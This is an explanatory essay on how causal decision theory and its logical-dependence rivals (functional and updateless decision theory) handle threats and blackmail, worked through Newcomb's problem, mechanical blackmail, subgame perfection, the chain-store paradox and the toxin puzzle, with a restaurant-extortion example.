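# Causal decision theory and its logical-dependence rivals under threat

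## Threats, predictors and the theories of choice

Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent should judge an act by what it would bring about. It prevails among theorists who distinguish an act's effects from the evidence it provides, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory are newer rivals, developed since 2009 largely outside universities. Their defenders hold that a choice can matter beyond its effects when someone else has predicted it and acted on the prediction. The disagreement is relevant to threats because people who make them often have some idea beforehand of who will give in.

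### The parts of a threat

A threatener makes a demand and backs it with a threat of harm, and the target must decide whether to give in. Suppose a customer tells the owner of a small restaurant to hand over $100, or he will post a false story of food poisoning. The demand, c, is $100. The harm, D, is the $2,000 in trade the owner would lose if the story were posted. The execution cost, k, is what posting it would cost the customer, say $50 for the evening's work and the risk that the review site closes his account.

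Since c is smaller than D, the owner loses less by paying than by getting the review. Once the owner has refused, posting the story only loses the customer $50. All his profit comes from owners who pay, so he has reason to judge whether an owner will pay before he makes the threat. This makes him a predictor, someone who forecasts another agent's choice and acts on the forecast before that agent chooses.

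Two probabilities describe how the forecast affects the owners. Let s be the chance that an owner who would pay receives the threat, and q the chance that an owner who would refuse receives it anyway. A customer who reads people well might threaten six in ten of the payers and, through misjudgement, one in twenty of the refusers, so that s = 0.6 and q = 0.05. If he never misjudged an owner and cared only for money, q would be zero. If he threatened every restaurant without trying to predict who would pay, s and q would be equal, and an owner's readiness to pay would have no bearing on whether the threat was made.

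In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a blackmail case with the same structure. Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If Donald refuses to pay and everything comes out, both suffer, because his secret becomes public and she is exposed as a blackmailer. Paying is better for Donald, and because Stormy knows this, she expects to gain by blackmailing him. If she knew that he would rather see them both exposed than pay, she would leave him alone. Schwarz presents the case as one of several in which, on the standard view, a person would do better to be irrational. Functional decision theorists reply that refusing is rational.

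### Expected utility

Decision theorists compare acts by their expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an essay by a supporter of functional decision theory, illustrates this with a walk and an umbrella. A dry walk is worth 10 without the umbrella and 8 with it; a wet walk is worth −5 without it and 2 with it. If the chance of rain is 20%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the walker should leave it at home.

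Taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, but many choices do affect the chances. The calculation then needs the probability of each state of the world *if* one performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who concludes that he should not study because studying is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly treats passing as settled, when studying makes it more likely.

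The "if" can be read in two ways. One is ordinary conditional probability, which measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state. The other measures how far the act would bring the state about. The two readings agree in the student's case, but they can differ in others. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

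### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two readings lead to different choices. An agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A. Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain.

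| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Given that the agent takes only box B, the chance that it is full is 0.99, and the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, the chance that box B is full falls to 0.01, and the act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows the theory therefore takes only box B.

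A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that the choice cannot change what is in box B. Let p be the probability that the box is already full. Taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is $1,000 higher whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. Philosophers call this an argument from dominance because the lower row is better in each column of the table.

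People who take one box nearly always leave rich, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. One-boxers regard this as strong evidence that they are choosing well. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone facing a full box would still have done better to take both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

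The disagreement arises even at accuracies far below 99%. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* makes the same point with a related game that uses the same sums of money, and argues that people are slightly accurate predictors of one another in ordinary life. This also applies to threats, since most threateners are guessing.

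### Four answers to the question of what to do

The theories at issue can each be put briefly:

- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** choose the act that it would be the best news to learn one had chosen.
- **Functional decision theory (FDT):** choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.
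- **Updateless decision theory (UDT):** follow the policy that looks best from the beliefs one held before the evidence came in, where a policy is a rule that gives an act for every observation one might make.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336 because they compute the same sum. This is logical dependence, the relation between two events that depend on the output of the same computation; the FDT literature calls it subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem supposes that the predictor worked out what her reasoning would conclude. When she imagines her reasoning concluding "take both", she also imagines that the opaque box is empty, so she takes only one box.

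EDT recommends the same choice because it counts any correlation between the act and the state, whatever its source. FDT, by contrast, ignores a correlation when the state does not depend on the agent's reasoning, as when a hidden medical condition makes people both fond of smoking and prone to cancer.

### How the theories arose

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969 as a conflict between two accepted principles, dominance and expected utility maximisation. Nozick reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was.

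In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to remove the clash. He proposed that expected utility should use the probability of a conditional ("if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one box") instead of a conditional probability. Since the act comes after the prediction and does not affect it, both principles then favour two boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978 and drew the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory. They separated an act's value as news from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants, and argued that a rational agent should maximise efficacy. In Lewis's own 1981 formulation, an agent divides her confidence among hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does, and weighs each act across them.

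The rival line of thought had academic forerunners, among them David Gauthier, who held that it can be rational to carry out a commitment that it was rational to make. Gary Drescher defended taking one box in *Good and Real* (2006), and Yudkowsky and Soares credit him with a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Much of the later work appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, started in 2009. *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, dates the first statement of what became updateless decision theory to 13 August of that year, when Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai wrote the post because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish his own "timeless" theory. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a record of everything it has observed,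 and to consider how to choose an output.

Yudkowsky's 2010 account of timeless decision theory still selected an act within each state of knowledge, whereas Dai's approach selected a whole policy. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented functional decision theory (FDT) as the successor to timeless decision theory and listed resistance to extortion among its benefits. FDT reached a leading philosophy journal in 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Levinstein and Soares concede a large gap in the theory, since a full statement of FDT would need to explain what would follow if a computation gave an output that it logically cannot give, and when two algorithms are similar enough to count together. They left both questions to later work.

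Published testimony suggests that most academic decision theorists do not accept FDT, but it comes mainly from critics and includes no survey. Schwarz, who refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, set out to explain why the theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy". The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, likewise described a disagreement between the rationality community around LessWrong and academic decision theorists. A hostile essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), puts the number of academic adherents at zero, though its author had counted Levinstein before issuing a correction. A reply on LessWrong objects that many accomplished philosophers now work in industry and that a good share of them accept some form of the theory.

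The two groups may be distant partly because they have different aims. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the academic indifference to a disagreement about what decision theory is meant to do. A theory of which act is best in a given situation can differ from a theory of which way of deciding serves an agent best without contradicting it, but the two conflict when both are offered as accounts of what a rational person should do now.

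### The dispute over threats

In Drescher's transparent-box problem, the agent can see the million in box B before she chooses, which puts her close to the position of someone who has just received a threat. CDT agents take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. EDT agents do too, because they already know that the box is full and their choice gives them no further evidence about its contents. An FDT agent takes only box B, reasoning that if her procedure led her to take both on seeing a full box, the predictor would most likely have left it empty.

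The restaurant owner has likewise seen what the forecast led to, because the customer is standing in front of him. If he considers only what his reply will cause, and believes that the customer will carry out the threat, he compares a loss of $100 with a loss of $2,000 and pays. If he follows FDT, he also treats the customer's forecast as depending on how he decides, and the customer would probably not have threatened an owner whose reasoning leads to refusal. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who already faces a blackmailer: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Yudkowsky and Soares hold that imagining a different decision while keeping an accurate prediction of it unchanged is like imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum. They and Schwarz disagree about whether the target, in choosing a reply, should treat the prediction that led to the threat as a settled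 fact or as dependent on the reply.

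## How causal decision theory responds to a threat

### The formula

Causal decision theory treats the prediction behind a threat as settled, and its formula shows how. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

V is the utility of the outcome, E its expected value, and x what the agent has observed. The do operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, works on a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the variable Act to that act, follows the arrows leading out of it, and recalculates everything they reach. All other variables keep their previous probabilities.

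The formula therefore treats observations and acts differently. An observation is evidence about its causes, so a falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger is not. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe evaluating an act as cutting the connections between the act and its causes. The agent first updates her beliefs about the past and present on what she has seen, then holds those beliefs fixed while she compares her options.

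The older versions by Gibbard and Harper and by Lewis do not use graphs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the various versions make equivalent recommendations when their background assumptions hold.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares test the theory on a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the money but fears exposure, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts him perfectly. When the program starts, it notifies him by letter, and he has just received that letter.

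The letter tells a CDT target that the program is running, and he takes this as given when he compares his two replies:

- **do(pay):** the program stops, and he loses $1,000.
- **do(refuse):** the program publishes the information, and he loses $1,000,000.

Paying is better by $999,000. The blackmailer made her prediction before he replied, so his reply cannot affect it, and he holds it fixed in both calculations. Oddly, the formula gives a value to refusing after the letter has arrived, even though this never happens because she never errs. That value is based on what refusal would cause, not on how likely refusal is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of step to imagining a working calculator that displays the wrong sum.

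The blackmailer can do the same calculation if she knows that the target follows CDT, would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, and will believe the letter. If she runs the program, she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses. If p is the chance that he pays, her expected gain is 1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars, which is above zero only when p exceeds about 99.9%. A CDT target is that predictable because his reasoning leads so plainly to payment. She therefore runs the program and he loses $1,000, whereas a target whose reasoning predictably led to refusal would never have received the letter.

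Because the program runs by itself, the target knows that refusing will cost him a million. The blackmailer uses the prediction to avoid starting the program on someone who will let it run.

The target would pay any sum below $1,000,000, so a blackmailer who understood his reasoning could demand far more than $1,000. In an earlier version of the case by Soares and Fallenstein, the target is an artificial agent that trades stocks, and a researcher with access to its source code demands $100 million. The threatened harm is a market crash, set off by a virus, that would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. A CDT agent pays here too, for the same reason.

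### When the threatener has to choose again

Suppose the blackmailer has no program. She can still demand $1,000, but if the target refuses, she must decide whether to publish the information herself. Publishing would cost her k, again $1,000,000. The two now face a short game with four possible endings.

| Course of events | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| She threatens and he pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
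| He refuses and she drops the matter | $0 | $0 |
| He refuses and she publishes | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction, working out the last choice first and using the answer to settle the choice before it. We assume that both parties follow CDT, that each knows the other does, and that they will never deal with each other again.

1. After a refusal, publishing would cost the threatener $1,000,000 and gain her nothing. She drops the matter.
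2. The target knows this, so he expects to lose nothing by refusing and $1,000 by paying. He refuses.
3. The threatener foresees the refusal and expects to gain nothing from the threat. If making it costs her anything at all, such as a small risk of arrest, she stays silent.

Removing the program completely changes the outcome, although the harm is as large as before and she predicts him just as well. The difference arises at the first step, where the threatener reasons as the target did in mechanical blackmail. She treats what has already happened as settled and chooses whatever leaves her best off from there. Because CDT agents reason this way, they are easy to threaten with a program and bad at making threats themselves without one.

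The result does not depend on k being large. The customer who threatened the restaurant owner would lose only $50 by posting his story, but if he follows CDT, cares only about money, and expects no later benefit from posting, he will not post after a refusal. An owner who knows all this keeps his $100.

### Which threats work on a CDT agent

A threat moves a CDT target only if he expects refusal to lead to the harm. An automatic threat meets this condition because the threatener has no later choice to make. Schwarz's story in *On Functional Decision Theory* is similar. If Donald doesn't pay, he exposes Stormy himself, so she never has to decide whether to carry out a threat.

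A threat can also work when the threatener would welcome carrying it out. A customer who bears the owner a grudge may enjoy posting the story more than he minds the evening's work. In that case k is negative, and he posts at the last step of the game. If k is exactly zero, the threatener has no reason either to post or not to. CDT does not determine which he will do, so the target has to guess.

Guessing is the usual position, and the formula covers it. A CDT target pays when

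c < (h₁ − h₀) × D

where h₁ is the probability of the harm if he refuses and h₀ its probability if he pays. The restaurant owner, with $100 to set against $2,000, pays if doing so lowers the chance of the false story by more than 5 percentage points. In the blackmail case, a reduction of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. When the harm is much greater than the demand, then, a slight doubt about the threatener's good sense will make a CDT target pay.

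The term h₀ also limits welcome threats. A customer who would enjoy posting the story might post it even after taking the money, in which case paying him buys nothing. His threat works only if payment changes what he will do, perhaps because it satisfies him or because he hands over the only evidence in exchange.

### Subgame perfection

Economists reached the same conclusion about empty threats without using the language of decision theory. Their basic solution concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The game without the program has a Nash equilibrium in which the blackmailer threatens and would publish if refused, and the target pays. He would lose $999,000 more by refusing, given her strategy. Because he pays when threatened, she gains $1,000 and loses nothing by planning to publish, since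 she never has to do it.

She would not follow the plan if he did refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling called such threats incredible, but as Kamiński (2017) recounts in a history of backward induction, the idea was hard to formalise. The economist Reinhard Selten supplied a definition in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that begins at some decision and includes everything that could follow it. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that a set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The blackmailer's plan fails in the subgame that follows his refusal, so it cannot be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

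In a standard example from economics, a firm is thinking of entering a market, and the established firm threatens a price war if it enters. In the entry game in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), the newcomer's best reply is to stay out if it believes the threat, and "out, fight" is a Nash equilibrium. But once the newcomer has entered, the established firm does better by accommodating it, so backward induction leaves only "in, accommodate".

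At each decision in such an argument, the player takes the past as given and compares what the available acts would cause from there on. This applies CDT at every point in the game and assumes that everyone expects everyone else to apply it. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly list game theory among the fields that use CDT under another name.

Subgame perfection discards a threat when carrying it out would be against the threatener's own interest and the target can be sure that he won't do it. It does not remove every threat. Selten (1976), in *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, allowed for a kidnapper who may kill his victim if the counter-offer is too low. *Kidnapping Model* (2017) extends this game and, like Selten, solves it by subgame perfection.

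### The chain-store paradox

Selten himself found a case in which the method gives an answer that is hard to believe. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974, published in a journal in 1978) describes a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local firm may open a rival shop. The firms decide one after another, and each knows everything that has happened so far. If a firm enters, the chain either cooperates by sharing the market or fights with low prices. The payoffs in each town are as follows.

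| | Local firm | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Firm enters, chain cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Firm enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain would like to threaten every firm with a price war if it enters. Compared with peaceful entry, staying out costs a firm 1, and a price war costs the firm 2 and the chain 2. In the twentieth town no later firm is left to deter, so the chain cooperates and the firm enters. Everyone can foresee this whatever happens in the nineteenth town, so fighting there would deter nobody. The chain therefore cooperates there too, and that firm enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 firms enter, the chain cooperates every time, and it earns 40.

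Few people would expect a real chain to behave like this, or real firms to count on it. A chain that fought the first few entrants might well frighten off most of the rest, and one that deterred all 20 firms would earn 100. Selten accepted the logic of the induction and called its conflict with plausible play a "disturbing disagreement". He thought explaining human behaviour required a theory of limited rationality, in which a person may understand the rational solution and still not act on it.

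Other economists questioned the induction itself. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, begins with a simpler game. The first player can take a fixed sum or pass the decision to a sensible stranger, who then chooses whether the first player gets $1 million and the stranger $1, or both get nothing. By backward induction, passing is worth $1 million. Most people Rosenthal asked would have taken a smaller fixed sum instead. He took this to mean that when the stakes are high, people do not rely completely on others to act in their own interest.

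Rosenthal proposed that a player should assign probabilities to the later moves of others and then reason backwards. Small doubts can grow as the reasoning moves towards the start. In one of his examples, two players take turns to stop the game or continue it, and each is more likely to choose the better option when its advantage is larger. At the last move, stopping has an advantage of 1 and a probability of 0.9. One move earlier, the 10% chance that the other player will continue cuts the advantage of stopping to 0.7 and its probability to 0.78. Further back, continuing becomes the better choice. Rosenthal argued that a similar effect would keep a large share of the firms out of the chain's markets.

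A second objection concerns what players should believe when something happens that the theory ruled out. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, supposes that the chain has fought the first seven entrants. The eighth firm can trust the proof that the chain will cooperate, or learn from what happened to the other seven. If it stays out, and the next eight firms do the same, the chain will have earned nine times 5, or 45, which is more than the 40 it would have earned by cooperating throughout, so fighting may have been rational. A defender of the induction can answer that players who are certain of each other's rationality and payoffs have nothing to learn from past fights, but seven fights give the eighth firm good reason to stop being certain.

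Even slight uncertainty about the chain from the outset can be enough to deter entry. Trockel describes two models from 1982 in which the firms think there is a small chance that the chain is unusual. In Kreps and Wilson's model, it may be a "strong" chain that profits from fighting even in the short run (a welcome threat). In Milgrom and Roberts's, it may be an "aggressive" chain that can do nothing but fight (an automatic threat). An ordinary chain then has reason to fight early entrants to build a reputation, and nearly all the firms stay out.

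These objections weaken the prediction that a CDT target will refuse an incredible threat. Kamiński reports that the criticism, supported by experimental evidence, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games. The objections do not affect CDT's formula, which tells an agent how to use her beliefs about other people without requiring her to believe that they are rational. Rosenthal's player, who treats others' moves as chance events, can therefore follow CDT.

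The restaurant owner's case shows how easily the prediction can fail. According to the induction, he should never have received a threat, so receiving one suggests that the customer may not fit the induction's assumptions. Suppose that one customer in a hundred would enjoy posting the story, always threatens to, and does so unless paid, while one in fifty of the others bluffs. About a third of all threats then come from customers who would carry them out. Paying is worthwhile for the owner if the chance of posting is at least 5%, so if he follows CDT he pays.

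### The causal theorist's defence

Causal decision theorists need to defend paying only in cases where the target has good reason to expect the harm. They argue that the threat is already in place when he chooses, so paying is the best act left to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. It distinguishes conditional rationality, which accepts the agent's present circumstances and does not count earlier mistakes against the act, from nonconditional rationality, which takes those mistakes into account. The target may have been foolish to let blackmailers learn that he gives in, and he may have had ways to commit himself to refusing beforehand, but regretting this will not stop the program once it is running.

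Schwarz makes the case with an extreme example. An indiscretion would ruin you if it came out, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it is obvious that you should pay. The certainty matters because CDT would otherwise count discouraging later blackmailers as a good effect of refusing.

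Schwarz also disputes the claim that CDT agents do worse. Among people who have received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better only when the comparison includes people whom blackmailers left alone because they would have refused. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should take those people into account, but he denies that this settles what someone who has already received the letter should do.

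The narrower comparison is awkward in mechanical blackmail, because a perfect predictor never sends the letter to anyone who would refuse, so the causal theorist is appealing to a loss that nobody suffers. If the predictor sometimes errs, a few refusers do lose the million, and they would have kept nearly all of it by paying. Schwarz thinks it insane to refuse, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay, and he grants that neither judgement can be proved from neutral premises.

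## What a causal reasoner can do before the threat arrives

A target who follows CDT pays once the blackmailer's program is running. Before she starts it, however, CDT can recommend a precommitment not to pay, which is a step that binds or changes his later choice in advance. If he makes himself unable to pay and she finds out in time, his act changes her forecast, which determines whether she runs the program. CDT takes this into account because it is a causal effect of his act. In mechanical blackmail, being unable to pay saves the target the $1,000 he would otherwise lose, so a CDT agent who saw the blackmailer coming would spend up to that amount on a precommitment.

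The advice is less one-sided when the threatener makes mistakes. Suppose the restaurant owner's customer threatens six in ten of the owners who would pay and one in twenty of those who would refuse. If the customer always stays silent once paid, an owner who would pay expects to lose 0.6 × $100 = $60. An owner who would refuse expects to lose 0.05 × h × $2,000 = $100h, where h is the chance that the customer posts the story after a refusal. Before the threat, committing to refuse is better if h is below 60%. After the threat, paying is better if h is above 5%. Between those values, under CDT, the owner should bind himself to refuse if he can still influence the customer's forecast, and pay if he can't.

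### Giving up the power to pay

The classic treatment of commitment is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits Schelling and other theorists of conflict with noticing that a person who wants to deter someone may gain from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information. A target also wants to deter the person who might threaten him. An owner has fewer options if he moves his savings into an account that needs his sister's signature. If he never reads messages from strangers, he will not learn of a demand, and a customer who knows this gains nothing by sending one.

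He can also delegate the decision. Kavka writes that the theorists considered delegating retaliation to people with a strong motive to punish, or to machines programmed to respond automatically. The owner could similarly pay a lawyer to reject every demand, or use banking software that blocks transfers to anyone who has threatened him.

These arrangements fail if the owner can undo them. If he can dismiss the lawyer, doing so becomes the cheapest way to save $1,900 once a credible threat arrives. A CDT owner will then dismiss the lawyer, and a customer who foresees this will ignore the lawyer from the start. The owner has to give up the power to pay permanently, or at least for longer than the threat will last, and the customer has to know he has done so. He then also can't settle an honest complaint quickly, or buy off the occasional customer who misjudged him and means to post the story.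 The threatener can bind herself too, and then it may matter who does it first.

### Reputation

A target who expects many threats may not need a commitment device. He can refuse early ones to earn a reputation, as an ordinary chain store fights early entrants in the models by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. This is rational under CDT because refusing affects what later threateners believe.

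Whether refusing is worth the money depends on how many later customers there are. Suppose that the first threat against the restaurant owner is automatic, so that refusing costs him $1,900 more than paying would. Each later customer would cost him $60 on average if he were known to pay. Even if all of them hear of the refusal and leave him alone, he needs at least 32 later customers to come out ahead.

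David Lewis points out in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that someone who has staked his reputation on a threat may have an ordinary reason to carry it out. Likewise, a target with a reputation to protect can refuse without departing from CDT, even after the threat has arrived.

This reason to refuse disappears when nobody relevant is watching or no further threats will come. Blackmail makes it hard to build a reputation because both sides usually keep the demand secret. Building a reputation also requires some initial doubt about the owner. If every customer were certain that the owner followed CDT and had only money at stake, and everyone knew which threat would be the last, the reasoning of the chain-store paradox would apply and an early refusal would persuade nobody.

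### Changing what one wants

Schwarz would protect the target by changing his desires, not his decision theory. In the blackmail story in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Donald might be so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than pay her. Refusing then has the better outcome by his own standards, so refusing is the right choice under CDT, and Stormy will not threaten him if she knows how proud he is. Schwarz uses this to answer an argument from evolution. Situations like blackmail have arguably been common in human history, so one might expect natural selection to have favoured people who refuse to give in. Schwarz replies that it could have done so by giving people a vengeful streak or a concern for others. If he designed an agent for a world like ours, it would follow CDT and care about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks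 hardly ever arises.

If payment would certainly prevent the harm and refusal would certainly bring it, the target must value defiance at more than D − c to refuse. That threshold is $1,900 for the restaurant owner and $999,000 for the target of mechanical blackmail. Pride worth $5,000 to a target would therefore protect him from the false review but not from the program, and a threatener who can choose among harms will look for one large enough to outweigh his pride. If she underestimates his pride and threatens him anyway, he suffers the full harm, and his only compensation is the satisfaction of having refused.

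Acquiring such a desire is also difficult. Kavka suggests an indirect route, in which a person starts a process, such as a course of re-education, that he expects to change his values. He compares this person to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. On this view, a person's future self is another delegate to whom he can hand the decision. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, raises the possibility that a fully rational agent could not have senseless and destructive revenge among its ends, because rationality may require more than serving whatever ends one has. Lewis allows that a person might implant the desire but thinks acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the act would satisfy that one desire without serving his desires as a whole.

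*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes a faster method in an example called Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous because the robber may kill the whole family anyway to lower his risk of arrest. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. The robber sees that threats no longer move the man and that the man is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone and soon leaves. The drug works even after the threat has been made because the robber has not yet decided whether to carry it out, so it would not work against a program that was already running.

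While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. David Gauthier, whose theory Parfit attacks, replied that these acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit then changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the beatings and the burning achieve nothing. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

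### Whether a resolution is enough

All these methods require the target to give something up. He would give up less if he just decided now to refuse and then stuck to the decision.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) gives the standard illustration of why this is hard. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you are rational you will not drink, and since you know this at midnight, it seems that you cannot intend to. A CDT target who resolves in January to refuse any threat that arrives in June has the same difficulty, because he can foresee that in June he would pay.

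Kavka came to the puzzle from nuclear deterrence. There the person who needs the intention is the one making the threat, but the structure is the same. The benefit comes from other people's knowledge of the intention, and acting on it would only do harm. His 1978 paper defines a Special Deterrent Situation by four conditions:

- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if a terrible and unjust attack occurs, since a bluff would probably fail.
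- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The harms of attack and retaliation are both very large, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack or less.
- After an attack, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka derives three paradoxes from this. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and good person cannot form that intention, even though forming it would be right. It can therefore be right for such a person to try to corrupt himself so that he can form it. Kavka explains the conflict by observing that forming an intention both ends deliberation and begins action, so it can be a good way to do the first but a bad way to do the second.

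In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier argued that if it was rational to adopt a threat, it is rational to carry it out. On his view, when deterrence fails, the defender should look back at his decision to adopt the threat, and retaliate if that decision was right given what he knew and he is in the situation he had planned for. Steven Brams and a co-author objected that Gauthier's calculations make sense only if some precommitment guarantees the retaliation.

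Lewis thought the inference itself was wrong. He wrote, "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." They are two acts, so it is consistent to approve of one and condemn the other, even if the first may cause the second. He applies CDT's method, judging each act by its own effects at the time of choice.

By the time he wrote *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier had partly changed his mind, but he still held that you should drink the toxin. He imagined that you could convince the donor by having yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. He argued that it would be rational to accept this for a million dollars, so it must also be rational to make up your mind to drink and spare yourself the night on the couch. Kavka's defender can agree that making up your mind would be the better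 method if it were available, but doubts whether a rational person can do it.

Gauthier retreated from his earlier position on threats. He now argued that an agent should keep a commitment if he can expect to do at least as well by keeping it as if he had never made one. Otherwise, he should do what is best from then on. A farmer who promises to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own passes this test, because once he has received the help, keeping his promise still leaves him better off than if he had promised nothing. A farmer who threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair unless his neighbour helps to maintain it fails the test if the neighbour refuses. Carrying out the threat would leave him without a usable lane, whereas if he had made no threat he would have maintained the lane alone. He has also learned from the refusal that making the threat was a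 mistake. Gauthier concluded that it is normally irrational to carry out a single threat.

A resolution to refuse resembles a threat, because the target has to act on it only when it has failed to deter the threatener. Suppose the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail makes a rare mistake and sends her letter to a target who has resolved not to pay. He will lose $1,000,000 if he keeps his resolution, whereas he would have lost $1,000 if he had never made it. Gauthier's 1994 test compares these two outcomes, and by that test he should pay. If he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the resolution.

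Gauthier allows one exception. An agent may carry out a threat that harms it because the threat is part of a general policy that has left it better off overall, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. The same could hold for a target whose policy of refusal has kept many threateners away, and Gauthier suggests that a policy of "threat resistance" may be rational. But he excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, whose failure would do the agent more harm than the policy could ever do it good. The same reasoning would rule out a target's refusal when refusing could ruin it.

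Parfit tests these ideas with a case about the target of a threat. You and I are alone on a desert island, and each of us can tell what the other is disposed to do. You threaten to set off a bomb whenever I disobey you, hoping to make me your slave, so I train myself to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier at one time accepted that it would be rational for me to refuse and die, because it had been rational to acquire the disposition. He later added the condition that I must still have reason to think acquiring it made my life go better. Parfit replies with a version in which the disposition saved my life some time ago and rescuers have just landed on the beach. My past gain still outweighs my future loss, so under the revised rule it is rational for me to die rather than give up a coconut, even though I could soon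 be free.

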